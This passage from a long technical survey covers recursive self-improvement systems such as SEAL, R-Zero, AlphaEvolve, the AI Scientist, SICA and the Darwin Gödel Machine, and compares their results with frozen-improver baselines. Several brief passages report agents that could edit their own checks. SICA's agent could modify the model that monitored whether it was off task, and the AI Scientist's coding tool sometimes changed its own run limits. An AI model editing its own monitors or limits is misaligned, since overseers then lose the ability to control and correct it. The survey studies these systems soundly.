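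A full run cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Most of the $15 went on having GPT-4o repeatedly process the agent's record of earlier rounds. This record grew as the run went on, so later rounds tended to cost more.

Yin and colleagues also repeated the maths experiment 100 times. In 92 runs the score dropped at some point, and in 14 the agent finished worse than it started. Another four runs crashed or stopped unexpectedly, typically when the agent broke its own improvement code. Most runs recovered from bad changes, partly because people had built in error handling. Removing it lowered the maths score by 14.8 points.

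The agent sometimes edited its improver. While working on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, it added more detailed error reports and a way to test changes in parallel. In another run on the same puzzle, it stopped asking a language model after six failed attempts, wrote an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. The search program greatly improved the task-solving part, but the experiments didn't measure how much the edits to the improver helped.

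These systems and the models they used are now mostly of historical interest. They have been replaced by coding agents such as SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edit whole code repositories and are tested on tasks based on real software problems. Li, Li and Li (2026) note in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that Gödel Agent has no archive of earlier codebases, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can branch from an older version. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) covers another successor, MetaSkill-Evolve, which uses a slow loop to improve the skill that controls a faster loop.

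### SEAL: writing its own training data

None of the systems above changes the base model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to write "self-edits", which contain new training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate.

SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, and the system finetunes a copy of the model on it. The copy then answers questions about the passage without access to the text. In the outer loop, the system discards the copies, keeps the self-edits that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write similar ones.

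One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and encyclopedia-style passages with questions. The self-edits were lists of things that followed from each passage. Accuracy depended heavily on what the model trained on:

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
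| The passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The untrained model's self-edits serve as a frozen-improver baseline. Training the model to write better self-edits added 7.3 points to that baseline with one passage and 2.8 points with 200. The training improved part of the improver, and it made a small model slightly better than a much larger one at writing the small model's training data. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Zweiger and colleagues also found that simply asking for longer self-edits helped.

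Another experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and simplified ARC puzzles. For each self-edit, the model chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples and set up the training. After learning on 11 puzzles, it produced successful self-edits 72.5% of the time on eight new ones, up from 20%. A human-designed set-up scored 100%, and the researchers had chosen puzzles it could solve, so the result is weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole.

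Each round on the passages took about six hours on two high-end GPUs, which many university groups could afford. The feedback still takes a lot of compute, because the system has to finetune and test a model for every self-edit, and each round needed 750 such trials.

When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for eight passages one after another, keeping each edit, the model gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages. This is catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. It matters for recursive self-improvement because the same weights write the next self-edit.

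*STABLE* (2025) attributes forgetting to the lack of any check on which edits to accept, and adds a check that can reject an edit or reduce its effect. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) instead uses the pre-update model to generate questions and answers about its existing skills. Mixing these into the new training data reduced forgetting in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### Self-training loops that level off or collapse

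SEAL still needed correct answers from outside the model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model wrote several answers to each prompt, graded them and was trained to favor the ones it graded highest. Its grading improved along with its answers, so each round of training could use better feedback than the last. The paper calls this "a kind of virtuous circle" but says the gains will probably level off in practice.

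*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that the self-rewarding experiments had shown gains for only three rounds. In its own tests, scores fell in the third round for both its new method and a version where the model graded itself. Reusing the same prompts in each round may have contributed to the fall.

R-Zero, from 2025, also writes its own questions. It starts with two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver. The solver answers each question several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the answers match that one, which is meant to make it write questions that are hard but solvable. The system then trains the solver on questions with moderate agreement, and training alternates between the two copies.

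Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters, with 10,000 candidate questions per round. The model's average score on seven maths tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and saw a similar rise and fall, with a peak in round four.

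Much of the trouble came from the questions. Li and colleagues found that 76.5% of the questions made sense in round one, but only 39.5% did in round five. Filtering by agreement lowered that share to 27.6%, probably because both people and models tend to give differing answers to a badly posed question. The questions also became repetitive, and by round five the five most common types made up 69% of the training set.

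To check that invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the base model on two versions of the same 1,273 questions. It scored 46.5% with the original set and 49.9% with a set in which another model had repaired the 507 invalid questions. The solver's answers also got worse, and by round ten its most common answer was right for only about 2% of the valid questions, so it was training mostly on its own wrong answers.

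Before the loop starts, the replacement, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labelled by a stronger model. A frozen copy of the base model checks for repeats. R-Quest avoided the collapse, but its best score rose only from 51.6% in the first five rounds to 51.9% in round ten.

R-Quest offers some evidence that improving the improver helps. The best score was 51.6% when the part that judges whether questions are valid kept learning, and 49.9% when Li and colleagues froze that part. However, the gain from a better judge didn't keep growing.

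Other self-training systems had similar trouble. The agent in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) did no better on any of four tests after round six, while the accuracy of its training questions fell from 68.5% to 43.6%. *AERO* (2026) reports that majority-vote answers were only 35% accurate by the fifth round, but attributes this to the questions getting harder. So falling accuracy isn't always a bad sign if the model's test scores don't fall as well.

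In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds. The system labelled an existing pool of questions, so it couldn't invent bad ones. However, R-Zero also peaked at about three rounds.

A fixed pool of data can instead run out of useful material. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model for geographical reasoning over six rounds. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3%, but the last round added only half a percentage point. The paper attributes the slowdown to limited data and tests a version that doubles the accumulated questions at each step. Doubling may well sustain the gains, but the compute per round is then no longer fixed.

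None of these scores measure safeguards, such as whether a model still refuses harmful requests after training itself.

### How good the base model has to be

The STOP results suggest that rewriting the improver helps only when the base model is above some threshold of ability, and that below it each rewrite tends to make the next one worse. This would explain why GPT-4 improved while GPT-3.5 and Mixtral declined, but three models and one main task are not much evidence.

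The threshold probably also depends on how well the system catches mistakes. In an invented example, a good rewrite raises the improver's score by 3 points and a bad one lowers it by 6. If the system keeps every rewrite, more than two-thirds of them have to be good for the score to rise on average. If it rejects three-quarters of the bad ones, only more than a third have to be good. A better check could therefore let a weaker model improve itself.

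The later experiments also suggest that there is no single level of ability above which self-rewriting works and below which it fails. SEAL worked with a model of only 1 billion parameters, which had to choose from a short list of options and got feedback based on correct answers. R-Zero and R-Quest started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, but only R-Zero collapsed. Even with GPT-4o, Gödel Agent ended up worse off in 14% of runs.

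To test whether self-rewriting requires a base model above some threshold of strength, researchers could run the same system with models of different strengths and compare each one with a baseline that uses the same model and budget but keeps the improver frozen. If there is a threshold, self-rewriting should do worse than the baseline with weak models and better with strong ones. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that weaker models might also succeed with a better scaffold and a larger budget, so the test would need to vary the scaffold too.

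## Automated AI scientists and evolutionary code search, 2024–2026

Language models can also improve AI indirectly, by doing research that helps build better models. From 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners automated the writing of whole machine learning papers. Google DeepMind automated the search for faster code, and in 2026 several people and companies used agents to tune the training of small language models. The model doing the research did not change during each run, so its discoveries could lead to a better research model only if a laboratory used them to train a successor.

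### The AI Scientist

People give Sakana's AI Scientist a small working experiment, such as code that trains a language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. As Lu, Lu and colleagues explain in *The AI Scientist* (2024), the system then goes through four stages:

1. A language model suggests changes to the experiment, plans how to test them and rates each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
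2. The coding assistant Aider edits the code, runs up to five experiments and takes notes. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, Aider gets up to four attempts to fix it.
3. Aider fills in a conference paper template from the notes and graphs, and the system looks for papers to cite.
4. GPT-4o writes five reviews, following the guidelines of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and combines them into a decision.

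A run of about fifty ideas took 12 hours on eight high-end GPUs, and the average cost was $10 to $15 per paper. The results depended heavily on the model. These are the figures for one of the three topics, diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise:

| Model | Ideas | Completed papers | Average review score | Cost of the run | Cost per completed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
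| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 38 | 3.8 | $250 | $7 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 16 | 3.7 | $300 | $19 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 31 | 3.3 | $10 | $0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 21 | 2.3 | $120 | $6 |

Papers accepted at NeurIPS score about 6 on average. Of the 41 ideas that GPT-4o generated and rated as novel, only 17 succeeded at the experiment stage.

Completed papers could still contain errors. Lu and colleagues examined one of the better papers in detail and found that its main results matched the experiment logs exactly. But the paper named the wrong type of GPU, since the system had no way of knowing which type it was using, and it called a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 an improvement on a measure where lower is better. One layer of its new network also did much less than the paper claimed. The automated reviewer caught only some of these problems. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage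 researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it works. Aider could edit any of the experiment's code, and this occasionally had unexpected results, such as changes to the system's own run limits.

In the full design, reviews of finished papers go back into the archive of ideas so later ideas can build on earlier results. In the reported runs, Lu and colleagues generated all the ideas before any reviews came in, because this was cheaper and faster. They saw no drop in the average review score, so either the feedback added little or the reviewer was too crude to detect the difference.

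### One accepted workshop paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the AI Scientist that can write its own starting code and replaces the first version's fixed list of experiments with a branching search. It runs several versions of an experiment in parallel, then debugs those that failed or extends the promising ones. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts to see which ones matter. The system usually takes between several hours and a little over 15 hours to produce a paper.

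Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers generated by The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) calls it the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass peer review.

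The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but didn't edit the papers. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The team lists naive ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the common failures.

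The newer automated reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 66% on papers from 2025, about the same as human reviewers. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. So many false acceptances would be a serious problem in a self-improving loop. If 10 out of 100 AI-written papers deserved acceptance, a reviewer with these error rates would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good.

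Yamada and colleagues found that review scores rose with newer base models and with more compute per paper. Both improvements came from outside the system, and adding compute breaks the fixed-compute condition. Two years after the first version, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still described building up an archive of knowledge as something the pipeline could do in the future.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

It is much easier to measure how fast a program runs than to judge a research paper. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is for problems with this kind of automatic score. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function to score the result. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

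1. The system picks a stored program to improve, along with others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background information from the user.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
4. The system makes the edits, runs the new program and scores it. It can use cheap tests first to weed out bad programs before running the expensive ones.
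5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the process repeats.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety, so the search doesn't get stuck on one approach. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, makes most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional, better ones.

AlphaEvolve's loop is fixed, but the system can improve its own prompts. Its language model can write additional instructions for them, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. When Novikov and colleagues switched off this prompt evolution, the search for faster matrix multiplication did worse on the same compute budget. They ran each version three times, so this is some evidence that a small amount of recursion helped, but it doesn't show whether the benefit grew from round to round.

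AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. It also improved the best known result on about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems. For many of the problems, it evolved search programs that each started from the best answer found so far. Early programs tended to make large gains, while later ones made fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve therefore improved its tools as it worked, but only for the problem at hand.

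Evolutionary code search can take a lot of computing. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions, but scoring a single program can take around 100 compute-hours. At that rate, testing 1,000 programs would take 100,000 compute-hours. Many mathematical problems take far less computing to score, and people outside Google can run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

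### Effects on Google's own computing

One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps decide which machine in a Google data centre should run each job. A machine can run out of processor time while it still has plenty of memory, which leaves the memory unusable. The program gives each available machine this score, and the scheduler prefers higher scores:

> score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the fraction of its free memory. If a job needs half of both, the score is −3. If it needs half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, the score is −5.8. The formula therefore gives higher scores to machines where the job would use similar fractions of both resources.

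Novikov and colleagues tested the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then deployed it across Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve also sped up one implementation of attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips, though other design tools found the same saving independently.

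A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These results show the method works well on many kinds of code, but the update doesn't measure how much any of the results improved later versions of AlphaEvolve.

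### Why a 23% faster kernel saves only 1%

AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to its own base model, Gemini, was a faster kernel for training it. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing large matrices into smaller pieces, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one engineers had written, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

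The difference between these percentages follows from Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the total time goes on one operation, and that operation becomes s times as fast, then:

> reduction in total time = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the kernel takes 1/1.23 ≈ 81.3% as long as before, a saving of 18.7%. For this to save 1% overall, the kernel must have accounted for about 5.3% of the training time. (If "23% faster" means that it takes 23% less time, the figure is 4.3%.)

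In a training run that would originally have taken 100 days, the kernel's share has fallen from about 5.3 days to 4.3. Making the kernel another 23% faster would save only 0.8 days, and doing it a third time would save 0.7. Even an infinitely fast kernel couldn't save more than 5.3 days, so to keep shortening training, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts of the process to speed up.

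Novikov and colleagues call the gains from this feedback "moderate" and say that each loop takes months. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1% in every six-month round, halving the training time would take about 69 rounds, or more than 34 years. Larger savings elsewhere would shorten this, but one successful kernel falls far short of rapid self-improvement.

The savings also have to make the next Gemini model better at proposing edits. Google could use the time saved for additional training, or finish sooner. Novikov and colleagues suggested the more direct route of training future base models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. They expected this to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve, but hadn't tried it.

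### Autoresearch on one GPU

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much cheaper experiment that runs on a single GPU. It uses a simplified version of nanochat, his code for training small language models. Karpathy (2026) describes an agent that changes the training code, trains a model for five minutes and checks whether the result has improved. The agent then keeps or discards the change and tries another.

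The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it didn't train on, and lower is better. Every experiment gets five minutes, so a change can't improve the score just by lengthening training. Garry's List reports a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

In Karpathy's best-known run, the agent found about 20 changes whose benefits added up. According to VibeCodeHQ, it worked for around 48 hours on a 12-layer model, and all of the changes also helped 24-layer models. Latent Space also reports about 20 additive changes that transferred. Metacritic Capital's *Recursive self-improvement* says the run lasted three days and the changes made training about 10% faster. That averages roughly half a percent per change.

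If the agent kept up 12 experiments an hour for 48 hours, it ran 576, and about one in 29 produced a change worth keeping. With so many trials on the same validation text, some changes could have appeared to help by chance. That they also worked in a 24-layer model makes this less likely, although such a model is still tiny by the standards of commercial laboratories.

The gains improved nanochat but not the agent that found them. Karpathy's agent runs on a separate, far more capable language model, which a slightly better nanochat model couldn't replace. It follows a file of written instructions that it doesn't edit during the search. Autoresearch therefore keeps the same agent from one experiment to the next, whereas AIDE² rewrites the research agent itself.

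Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to use the same approach. Under his plan, groups of agents would tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger ones (Fortune, 2026). He acknowledged that this would be "a lot more complex at scale", since his agent only had to deal with about 630 lines of code. Larger models also take more compute to test, so a laboratory can't check hundreds of ideas at full scale the way autoresearch can in five-minute runs.

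### The speedruns

The company Recursive has used its own research system on the same kind of task. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* compares its results with the previous best on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Bits per byte after a small, fixed amount of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
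| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds to train a small model to a set level | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 kernels, out of an ideal 1.0 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

On NanoChat, Recursive's version reached the old score 1.3 times as fast, cutting training time by about 23%. On the NanoGPT speedrun, it saved 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%. The kernel result closed 18% of the gap to the estimated ideal.

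The smaller gain on NanoGPT isn't surprising, because people had been optimising that task for much longer. According to a history quoted by Metacritic Capital, the record started at 45 minutes on eight GPUs in early 2024, and other contributors cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. A search that starts from a less polished program has more easy improvements to find, so the larger gain on NanoChat doesn't necessarily mean Recursive's system is better at research on NanoChat than on NanoGPT. The comparison also uses only final scores and doesn't control for search budget.

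Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much larger test, with 153 autonomous attempts at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that focuses on optimisers. It covered 18 models, each run more than once. Each attempt had eight high-end GPUs for up to eight days. That is up to 1,536 GPU-hours, 32 times the 48 GPU-hours of Karpathy's two-day run.

Prime Intellect is unsure whether the methods agents find in these speedruns will work at larger scales or be useful for real model training. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a trick that saves two seconds on a small model helps the agent's successor only if it also saves time on a model thousands of times larger.

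### Getting the gains back into the base model

For improvements like these to compound, a better model has to find bigger improvements, and those have to help produce an even better model. Anthropic has evidence for the first condition. It gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

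So the improver got far better at this task within a year because Anthropic trained new models. The test doesn't show how much of that progress came from earlier Claude models' work. The 52-fold figure applies to one small program with plenty of room for improvement, while experts have already worked a lot on the code for training a leading model. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain is a better guide to how much a single success helped there, though it comes from older models.

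Anthropic also tested Claude agents on a more open-ended problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

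## SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that edit themselves, 2025

Karpathy's autoresearch agent edited a training program but not its own scaffold. In 2025, two research groups gave coding agents their own source code to improve. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) came from the University of Bristol and the company iGent AI, and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI. In their SWE-bench Verified runs, both mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model. The first version of each agent solved about a fifth of the tasks, and the best version solved about half.

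### SICA's loop

In ADAS, a fixed meta agent designs the agents that do the tasks. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had one agent do both jobs, hoping that better coding would lead to better self-editing. Their loop has three steps:

1. Test the newest version on a set of benchmarks, and store its code and results in an archive.
2. Take the best version so far and have it look through the archive for something to improve.
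3. Have that version edit its own code, which produces the next version.

The best version is the one with the highest utility, which depends on speed and cost as well as accuracy:

> U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost counts only up to $10 per task, and time only up to 300 seconds. The system stops an agent that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility for that task, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct solution. An agent that gives a wrong answer after one minute, at a cost of $1, gets 0.425, while an agent that has already solved the task for $2 but is still running at the time limit gets 0.35.

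SICA's first version could already open and overwrite files, run shell commands and delegate work to sub-agents. Another language model checked, every 30 seconds by default, whether the agent was stuck or off task. The agent could edit all of these parts.

The main run produced 15 new versions and cost about $7,000 in model fees. It used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and two benchmarks that the agent put together when Robeyns and colleagues prompted it to. One of these tested file editing, and the other asked the agent to find where a piece of code defines a given name. These are the scores of some of the versions:

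| Version | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% |
| 8 | 27% | 64% | 93% | 33% |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% |

The main result is that the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The agent began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote tools that could edit part of a file. Version 9 added a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python code.

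The other gains were small. The LiveCodeBench score rose by six points, or three problems out of 50, after falling by 11 points along the way. In a separate run on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the agent's average score started at 76% and barely improved. One of its sub-agents used OpenAI's o3-mini, which scores 87% and 79% on these tests without any scaffold, so the full agent did worse than one of its parts. The main agent often just handed the question to this sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA added interfered with a model that could already reason.

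Even the SWE-bench result is less impressive than it looks. With 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and 53% is the highest of 16 scores on the same tasks. Version 9 had already scored 47%, solving only two fewer tasks than the final version.

The starting score was also unusually low for this model. Anthropic reported 49% on the full benchmark for the same Claude model, using a simple prompt and two hand-written tools. Robeyns and colleagues say that their five-minute limit probably lowered the early scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster file editing. SICA therefore recovered much of what the base model could already do with a decent scaffold and more time.

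The SICA paper doesn't report a frozen-improver baseline, so its results don't show how much SICA gained from becoming a better improver. The DGM experiments include that control.

### The DGM's loop

SICA always builds on its best version. Robeyns and colleagues found that this could trap it, because early ideas strongly influenced later ones, and a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often kept producing variations on it. The DGM can branch from any working agent in its archive. According to the March 2026 version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, each round goes like this:

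1. The system picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request by editing a copy of its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
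5. On SWE-bench, a child that solves more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The staged tests save money because the system abandons broken agents after 10 tasks, but they cover a narrow range of software. The first 60 tasks come from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx. Of the full 200, 153 come from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy.

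The choice of parent depends on how well an agent scores and how many working children it already has. If α is the fraction of tasks it solved and n is its number of working children, its weight w is:

> s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))
>
> w = s / (1 + n)

The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents. Suppose the archive contains the starting agent, one child and one grandchild:

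| Agent | Score | Working children | s | w | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 4% |
| Child | 50% | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 46% |
| Grandchild | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 50% |

The grandchild has slightly better odds than its parent despite its lower score, because the system hasn't built on it yet. The starting agent still has a 4% chance. In the SWE-bench run, two of the winning agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, but later agents in the line reached new highs.

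### From overwriting files to replacing text

The DGM's starting agent had a shell and a basic file editor. The editor could display a whole file or overwrite a whole file, but it couldn't change part of one. To fix one line in a 1,000-line file with this tool, the model had to write out all 1,000 lines, and could introduce a mistake in any of them. (It could also make small changes through the shell, if it thought of that.)

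One of the agents in the winning line removed the overwrite command and added string replacement. The model now gives the exact text to remove and the text to put in its place. In simplified form, the new tool works like this:

```
if the old text appears exactly once in the file:
    replace it with the new text
else:
    leave the file alone and return an error
```

The "exactly once" condition keeps the tool from changing the wrong line when the same text occurs in several places. After an error, the model can try again with a longer piece of text. The agent also wrote tests for the new tool, covering a successful replacement, missing text and repeated text.

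This edit is sensible, but the idea wasn't new. Anthropic had tried several ways of editing files with the same model and found string replacement the most reliable. Its hand-written tool has the same single-match rule and uses the same names, `old_str` and `new_str`, for the two pieces of text.

The winning SWE-bench agent was the product of six edits. Besides string replacement, these let it:

- check that it had changed more than the tests, and try again if it hadn't
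- view selected lines of a file
- summarise a conversation that had grown too long for the model
- produce up to three solutions and choose between them
- see its earlier solutions and their test results when making a new attempt.

Several of these use more model calls on each task. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

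### What the DGM gained

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. OpenHands, an open-source agent written by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same base model. The DGM therefore roughly matched good human engineering, starting from a deliberately simple scaffold.

On Polyglot, o3-mini solved the tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agents. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225. The smaller gain on the full set suggests that the search partly fitted its own 50 tasks. If the agents scored the same on those 50 tasks in the full evaluation as in the search, their score on the other 175 doubled from about 14.3% to 28.6%, a gain of about 14 points instead of 24.

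The SWE-bench result has no equivalent check, because the 200 tasks used to measure the 50.0% score were also used in identifying the best agent. Some of the 30-point gain could come from the same kind of fitting.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three versions of the system, each with one feature removed. In the frozen-improver baseline, the starting agent made all the edits. The greedy version always branched from the best agent, as SICA does. The version without an archive always built on the latest agent that could still edit code.

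| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy selection | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the frozen improver, a fixed agent that improved other agents without rewriting itself, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, almost two-thirds of the full DGM's 30-point gain. On Polyglot the score rose by 14 points, compared with 24 for the full DGM. Self-rewriting therefore accounts for at most the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

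The archive seems to matter more than self-rewriting. Without the archive, a bad edit stayed in every later version, and the agent gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

Curiously, the greedy version did no better than the frozen improver on SWE-bench, even though its agents rewrote themselves. Perhaps self-rewriting helps only when the search can return to older agents. To test that, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a fourth control, with greedy selection and a frozen improver.

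### How solid the remaining 11 points are

A difference of 11 points on 200 tasks is 22 tasks. If you treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

> √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.39 × 0.61/200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

The gap is a little more than two standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 points. The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because both agents attempted the same tasks. With only 60 tasks, the standard error would be about 9 points, and an 11-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

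An agent can also get a different score when it attempts the same tasks again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running each of their agents ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. On 200 tasks, that would be about 2.4 points for one agent's score, or 3.4 for the difference between two agents. This noise alone is unlikely to produce an 11-point gap.

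Luck in the search is harder to rule out, because Zhang and colleagues report one SWE-bench run of the full DGM and one of each baseline. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) used twelve runs for each setting in an experiment that needed less compute.

The Polyglot evidence is better. Three full runs of the DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, against 28.0% for the frozen improver. If the frozen improver's results varied by a similar amount, luck would be unlikely to explain the gap of almost 13 points. But three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, and the frozen improver had only one run. All of these runs also used the same 50 tasks, on which the DGM's gain was larger than on the full benchmark.

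There is also some direct evidence that the improver got better. On SWE-bench, 41 of the DGM's 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the frozen-improver run. The improved agents seem to have been less likely to break their own code, a skill that self-improvement needs. This measure isn't perfect either, since related agents can share strengths and faults.

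A system with more working agents also has more chances of a lucky score. The DGM reports the score of its best agent, and it had 41 working agents to the baseline's 26. This could make the gap look larger even if the extra agents were no better on average.

### The extra $12,000

Both runs had 80 rounds, but the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the frozen-improver run about $10,000, so their total resources were not equal.

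Much of the difference probably comes from testing. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a 60-task test at $350. At that price, testing 41 working agents would cost about $14,000, and testing 26 about $9,000. The better agents also cost more per task, and the most promising ones went on to the 200-task test.

| SWE-bench run | Cost | Points gained | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen improver | $10,000 | 19 | $526 |
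| Full DGM | $22,000 | 30 | $733 |
| Difference | $12,000 | 11 | $1,091 |

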